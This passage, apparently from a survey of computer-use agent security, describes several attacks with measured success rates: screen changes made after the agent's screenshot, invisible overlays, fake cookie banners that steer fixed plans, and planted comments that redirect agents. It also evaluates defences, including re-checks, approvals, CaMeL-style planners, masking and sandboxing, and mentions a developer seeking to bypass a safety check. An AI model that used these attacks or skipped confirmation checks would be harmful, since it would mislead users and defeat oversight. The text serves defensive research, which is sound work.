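In Xu's experiments, the attacker already has a program running under the user's account. This program changes the screen one second after the agent takes its screenshot. Each figure below is the share of 45 attempts in which the agent's click reached the attacker's window or, for the invisible layer, sent a form to the attacker's address.

| What appears after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
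|---|---|---|---|
| A window that fills the screen | 66.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| A small window over the button | 100.0% | 57.8% | 0.0% |
| An invisible layer over the web page | 100.0% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

Qwen's clicks landed 5 to 20 pixels below the small window, which Xu had placed where Claude tends to click, so its 0% isn't a sign of caution. An attacker who had studied Qwen could move the window to where Qwen clicks. Less conspicuous changes failed with Claude. It never clicked a banner in the corner of the screen, because the banner covered nothing it was trying to click, and it mostly stopped when a warning box appeared in the middle.

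Xu's attacker already has a program running under the user's account. Such a program can often read the user's files and control the mouse itself, so the attacker may have little need for the agent. The attack makes more sense if the attacker wants the agent to be blamed, or wants to use an approval the user has already given.

Jiang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who controls only a website. They tested ten open-source agents on nine web pages they had built and five real sites. Besides layout changes, they tested steps that expire and changes in information. For example, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less, but the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is processing.

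Seven of the ten agents click at coordinates, and all seven failed in all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, give the browser a reference to the element itself, such as its entry in the page's structure. If a pop-up covers the button, the click still goes to the button or produces an error. These three avoided all five layout problems but failed in the other nine cases, because clicking the right button doesn't protect against other changes, such as a new price.

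The layout attacks are useful even to a malicious site's owner, who can already decide what every button does, because the screenshot contains nothing deceptive. Neither a scanner nor the model finds planted instructions or deceptive buttons, since none exist when the screenshot is taken.

Phones have the same problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested six Android agents on 15 attack tasks, which included installing an app and getting access to the photo album. Every agent completed at least 10 of them, and two completed all 15.

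### Looking again before the click

Jiang and colleagues added a reminder about page changes to the system prompt, but the attacks worked as often as before. This is unsurprising, since the model has already chosen the action by the time the click happens.

Their own defence is a browser monitor that records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model computes its next action. Just before the click, the harness checks this record, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the click and notifies the user. They tested the monitor with one agent, running each of the 14 cases ten times, and none of the failures occurred. It added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

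About 0.13 seconds still pass between the last check and the click. An attacker could act in that time, but only by correctly guessing when the model will finish processing, which varies from step to step.

Xu's defence works on the whole desktop. Just before the click, it takes a second screenshot and compares it with the one the model used. It cancels the click if the 160-by-160-pixel square around the target looks different, if more than 0.2% of the rest of the screen has changed, or if a new window has a suspicious title. With Claude, it blocked all 180 attempts that used a visible window, in under 0.1 seconds each.

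Comparing screenshots was useless against the invisible layer because the two screenshots were practically identical. It stopped only one attempt in 45, by accident, because of an animation in the browser. No screenshot comparison can detect a change that isn't visible. Xu proposes adding a monitor inside the page, which might detect such a change but can't detect a desktop window that covers the browser. An agent that uses both a browser and other programs would need both checks.

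False alarms are the main practical worry. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates will cause unnecessary pauses, and on a page like the Forbes homepage, those same updates are why the check is needed. Xu's limit of 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen, or a 64 by 64 square, which a video or a new chat message would easily exceed. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but with so few, the true rate could be almost 10%, which would mean about 25 interruptions in a 250-step task.

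Checking only the target would cause fewer false alarms. OpenAI's parcel example does this. Just before the click, the harness looks up where the control is now and refuses to click if the coordinates fall outside it. This catches a control that has moved, but it wouldn't catch a pop-up covering a control that has stayed in place, because the coordinates would still match and the sample code would click whatever is on top.

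All of these methods leave some time between the check and the click, and only the browser or the operating system could remove it. Jiang and colleagues suggest a command that clicks only if the element is still in the same place with the same properties, and otherwise reports an error. Databases and file systems have offered similar operations for decades, but browsers don't yet offer one to agents.

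## Checks and limits outside the model

Rechecking the screen before a click doesn't help if an attacker has fooled the model into choosing that click, so developers also use protections that can still work when this happens.

| Protection | How it works | Stage it guards |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | a person or a separate program accepts or rejects a proposed action | between action extraction and the action API |
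| Fixed plans | a model decides what to do before it can read untrusted content | the model's input |
| Isolation | the agent runs on a machine with little to steal or damage | the effects of an executed command |

### How the companies handle approval

Gemini's reply can include a safety decision along with the proposed command. According to Google, an internal safety system classifies the action as allowed, blocked or needing confirmation. If the action needs confirmation, the harness has to ask the user and report the user's consent in its next message. Seven policy categories help determine when to ask: payments, sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to files, consent banners and legal agreements. Developers can switch off some of these policies, for example to let an agent archive old log files without asking.

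Google relies on the harness to ask the user for confirmation. In Google's sample code, the confirmation function prints the reason and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is a placeholder, but if a developer copied it unchanged, the harness would approve every action that required confirmation.

OpenAI's equivalent is the pending safety check, which is attached to a proposed action and has an ID, a type and a message. Snapdo's *GPT-5.4 Computer Use Safety Checklist for Repeatable Agent Runs* lists three types: malicious instructions, irrelevant domains and sensitive domains. The API returns an error until the harness acknowledges the check. The acknowledgement is only data sent by the harness, so it doesn't prove that a person approved the action. In a 2025 forum post, *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer who kept getting this error asked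 how to make the agent ignore it and continue. OpenAI's current sample stops at any pending check, and the company tells developers to add an approval step only if their application can handle one.

Anthropic lets developers decide which commands need approval. It advises them to ask before each command in a batch, which matters because a batch can mix harmless commands with a risky one, such as typing a message and then pressing Enter to send it. OpenAI tells developers to stop a batch before the first action that needs confirmation. If the model writes code, one approval can cover a whole script, so OpenAI recommends enforcing permissions inside the functions the script calls.

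OpenAI also sorts actions by how much consent they need. The user must complete the last step of a password change. The agent must ask for permission immediately before deleting data, sending a message, completing a payment or installing new software. It can log in to a site or upload a file without asking again if the user gave permission in the original request.

A model can also ask for confirmation on its own, but an attack that fools the model may stop it from asking. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its Operator agent asked in 94% of the cases in a confirmation test, including every financial transaction. These requests are separate from the API's safety checks. One developer found that the model asked for confirmation while the list of pending safety checks was empty (*How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*).

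### What can a person judge from a click?

A person can't judge a click from its coordinates any better than an automatic rule can. A useful confirmation prompt would show the current screen with the target marked and explain what the click is supposed to do, but the explanation may come from a model that an attacker has deceived.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. A click on "Send" looks the same whether the recipient is a colleague or an impostor whose address the agent copied from an email ten steps earlier. The paper also cites research showing that people rarely notice when a compromised agent is deceiving them. Another study it cites found that supervising a GUI agent helps people avoid manipulative interfaces but narrows their attention and adds mental effort.

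Most approval prompts contain much less information than this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that agent products mostly ask for approval of individual commands and show the raw command on a single line. The most informative displays, such as a list of changes to a file or a summary of a plan, are the rarest.

### Approval fatigue

Asking the user to approve every action is impractical for long tasks. At ten seconds per prompt, a 250-step task would take about 42 minutes of the user's time.

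People also stop reading approval prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately.

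*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action had gone through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Because the paper examined only reported problems, these figures don't show how often people approve harmful actions. Much of the other evidence is about coding agents rather than agents that click, but people are unlikely to review click coordinates more carefully than commands.

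*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking users to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. As a hypothetical example, suppose one system asks only about the riskiest actions, which include 90% of the harmful ones, and an alert user rejects 80% of the harmful actions it asks about. That stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all harmful actions. A second system asks about every action, and its tired user rejects only 30% of the harmful ones. Because users tire, the best number of prompts is usually well below the maximum.

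*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies permission, so a refusal may not end the attack.

### A checker that never sees the screen

A second model could approve actions instead of a person, since a program doesn't get tired. If it receives only the user's request and the proposed action, an attacker can't attack it through text or altered pixels on the screen. It could easily reject a command to open a gardening site when the user asked for a library's opening hours.

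A checker that sees only the user's request and the proposed action is almost useless for clicks, because `click(450, 320)` fits any request. The harness could also give the checker the button's name or the agent's reason for the click, but this extra information would make the checker easier to deceive. The page's owner may have written the button's name, and an attacker may have influenced the agent's reason through the page it read.

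This kind of checker therefore works best for commands that name what they act on, such as a web address, a file name or an email recipient. The two-channel click checker described earlier looks at the screen to see what a click's coordinates refer to, but this exposes it to any malicious content displayed there.

### Plans written before the agent reads anything

Willison proposed a stricter separation in 2023, using two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted content. That content goes to a quarantined model, which can't use tools.

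Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in 2025 with CaMeL, a system for agents that call named tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the planner turns the user's request into a program, which an interpreter runs. When the program needs a fact from an email or a web page, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores it as a variable. A planted instruction can change the value of that variable but can't add a step to the program.

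An attacker can cause harm just by changing a value the program uses. If the program emails a report to an address found in a document, an attacker who controls the document can redirect the report by changing the address. CaMeL therefore tags every value to control how it may be used, and checks a policy before each tool call. A policy might forbid sending private files to an address that came from an untrusted document.

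This is harder with computer use because the planner can't see the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a complete program in advance, with branches for everything the agent might encounter. For the sign-up example, the program would work roughly like this:

1. Ask the quarantined vision model to describe the screen.
2. Ask whether the description matches a sign-up page. If it doesn't, follow a fallback branch.
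3. Ask whether a cookie banner is in the way. If there is one, find its button and click it.
4. Ask for the coordinates of the Submit button and click there.

The planner never receives the answers, which the interpreter uses to choose a branch or fill in coordinates. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies, partly because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for tasks with named tools. Roughly half of each program was fallback steps that never ran. In principle, a user could approve the whole program once instead of approving each click, but few users could review a program that long.

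### How much performance is left

Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. They tested it on 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. With the protection, the model solved 62 of them (57%) when it had five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) with one attempt. To benefit from the extra attempts, a real user would need some way to pick out the successful one.

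They also report that a small open model solved 29.0% of all OSWorld tasks with protection, up from 24.4% without it, a relative improvement of 19%. But the protected agent had three attempts. With one attempt, it solved 22.0% by the same measure, slightly less than the unprotected agent.

Two later papers retested the design while proposing their own. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) proposes a design called SA-CUA. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) tests its design on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. None of these results involves an attack.

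| Design | Test | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | 36 OSWorld tasks | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| Foerster and colleagues | 400 WebArena tasks | 55.1% | 13.2% |
| SA-CUA | 36 OSWorld tasks | 58.3% | 30.6–38.9% |
| Secure-CUA | 400 WebArena tasks | 55.1% | 53.6% |

The figures for Foerster and colleagues' design come from researchers with a competing design. The WebArena test used the older GPT-5 as the planner, and a stronger planner might do better. But an agent that fails about nine tasks in ten isn't much use, even if it is safe.

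### Steering a fixed plan

A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding steps, but the attacker can still influence which branch the program takes and where it clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

In their example, an attacker can guess that the program will look for a cookie banner, because many websites have one. The attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner, and the vision model returns the advertisement's coordinates. The click then opens the attacker's site, even though the program has run exactly as written.

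One defence tested compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure. It caught the fake banner in a simple advertisement, because the structure labelled it as an advertisement, but missed it in a more flexible format that let the attacker replace the label. The second defence used another model to check the answer against the screenshot and the instruction, but had difficulty rejecting fake banners without also rejecting legitimate actions. Computed pixel changes got past both defences.

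Choudhary and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed without changing the branch. On a simulated forum, the program was supposed to upvote a particular post, but planted content made the vision model return the position of another post's downvote button. The attack worked in four of five runs.

Fixed plans still make attacks much harder. The attacker can't make the agent open a terminal if no branch of the program does so, and has to predict what the program will look for. It is easy to predict that the program will look for a cookie banner, but manipulating a bank transfer would probably take several coordinated deceptions against a program the attacker has never seen.

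### Hiding only the untrusted parts of the screen

The newer designs let the planner see part of the screen, so it can plan one step at a time.

Secure-CUA covers untrusted regions, such as reviews and advertisements, with labelled placeholders. For each action, the planner writes a small program that fixes which queries the agent may make about the hidden content and how it may use the answers. Suppose a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The program fixes the action (typing) and the field (Description), and the review supplies only the text. If the review contains an instruction to use the Title field instead, the agent types that instruction into Description with the rest of the review. A separate model locates the field on the masked screenshot, so the review can't misdirect the click either.

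This design lost only 1.6 percentage points in the WebArena test, though it took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. But Choudhary and colleagues wrote by hand the rules for what to hide, which isn't practical for every website. They also assume that the rules catch everything an attacker controls. If that holds, Secure-CUA should block attacks by design, so they didn't measure attacks on it.

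SA-CUA produces its rules automatically. It hides everything by default, then uncovers parts of the screen that only the site's or program's developer can change. On 160 hand-labelled screens, it never uncovered free text that an outsider could have written. It also hid 62% or 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model wrote the rules, and this helps explain why it completes fewer tasks.

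Sometimes the agent needs a value that is hidden from the planner. For example, the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends "termcolor". The planner first works out the expected answer from trusted sources, such as its own knowledge, without seeing the post. Ordinary code then compares that answer with the post's recommendation, and the agent can use the recommended name only if they match. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't persuade the planner to choose a different package.

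In tests on 185 attack tasks, no attack succeeded against SA-CUA or Foerster and colleagues' design. Without protection, up to 46.2% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the type of task. Foerster and colleagues' design completed far fewer of the users' tasks than SA-CUA did.

Whether such protection is worthwhile depends partly on how well the model resists attacks by itself. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their harder attacks on Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's normal safeguards. None succeeded, and the agent completed all ten tasks. Two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, both using emails from a sender who imitated a colleague. Ten attempts are too few to rule out an attack success rate as high as 25% against Opus 5. But for everyday tasks, many users would reasonably prefer an agent that completes them all to one that completes half as many with a guarantee. The guarantee makes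 more sense when a single mistake would be very damaging.

SA-CUA doesn't keep information confidential, so the agent could still reveal something private in a public post. It also can't do some tasks safely, such as finding a laptop with a certain feature when the only evidence is the seller's own description.

### Isolating the machine

Isolation limits the damage if an attack succeeds. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI recommend running the agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) or a container (a lighter way to separate programs on one computer). If a hijacked agent fills the memory or deletes every file, the user can discard the environment and start a new one.

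OpenAI's sample container gives the agent minimal privileges. The agent runs as an ordinary user, not an administrator. The container holds no personal files or passwords, and it can't connect to the internet, the host's network or other containers. When it stops, Docker, the program that runs it, deletes everything inside. OpenAI also tells developers not to give the container access to Docker's control socket, since a program that can use the socket can start new containers with access to the host's files.

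Agents that write code need a security boundary outside the programming language. OpenAI warns that restricting which Python functions a script can use does not provide one.

Most useful tasks need the internet, so the next limit is an allowlist, which names the sites the agent may reach. Google says a blocklist of prohibited sites is a good starting point but an allowlist is more secure, because nobody can list every malicious site in advance. The network should enforce the allowlist, because a rule in the system prompt depends on the model following it.

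An allowlist doesn't make the content of a permitted site safe. If it permits a site that hosts the user's project, it also permits the comments strangers leave on that site. Seip and colleagues assume that every site their agent visits is trustworthy, but most of their attacks are still possible because strangers can post on those sites.

Withholding credentials limits what a hijacked agent can do in the user's name, but it also limits the agent's usefulness. An agent with no access to the user's email can't send any messages from it, including replies the user wants. Letting the user log in and then hand over the browser keeps the password from the agent, but the agent can still do most things the account allows. A separate account with fewer rights is a better compromise where the service offers one.

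### A page that sends the agent elsewhere

Suppose a user asks an agent for a library's opening hours. A visitor has posted a comment on the library's page telling AI agents to open an unrelated gardening site first. The site is harmless, and the agent treats the instruction as valid.

| Protection | Does it stop the visit? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for Google's risk categories | probably not, since opening an ordinary site isn't one of them | very few prompts |
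| Approval for every new site | yes, if the user reads the prompt | one interruption per site |
| Plan fixed in advance | yes, because the planner never reads the comment | the agent may not find the opening hours if the page is unusual |
| Untrusted regions hidden | yes, if the rules hide the comment | slower, and may hide useful information |
| Network allowlist | yes, whatever the model decides | the agent can't follow useful links to other sites |
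| Virtual machine without credentials | no, but the site gains very little | the agent can't use the user's accounts |

The allowlist is the best choice here because the user's request involves only one site, so blocking the others has almost no downside. It would be much less practical for comparing every library in the region, since nobody would know in advance which sites the agent needed. OpenAI's check for irrelevant domains is meant for such cases, although it depends on a classifier to identify those domains correctly.

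A small change to the attack can require a different protection. If the comment tells the agent to post a reply on the library's own site, the allowlist permits it. However, an agent that isn't logged in may be unable to post, and Google's category for messages may trigger a prompt. If the library itself wrote the instruction, the designs that hide untrusted regions would leave it visible, because they treat the site owner's content as trusted.
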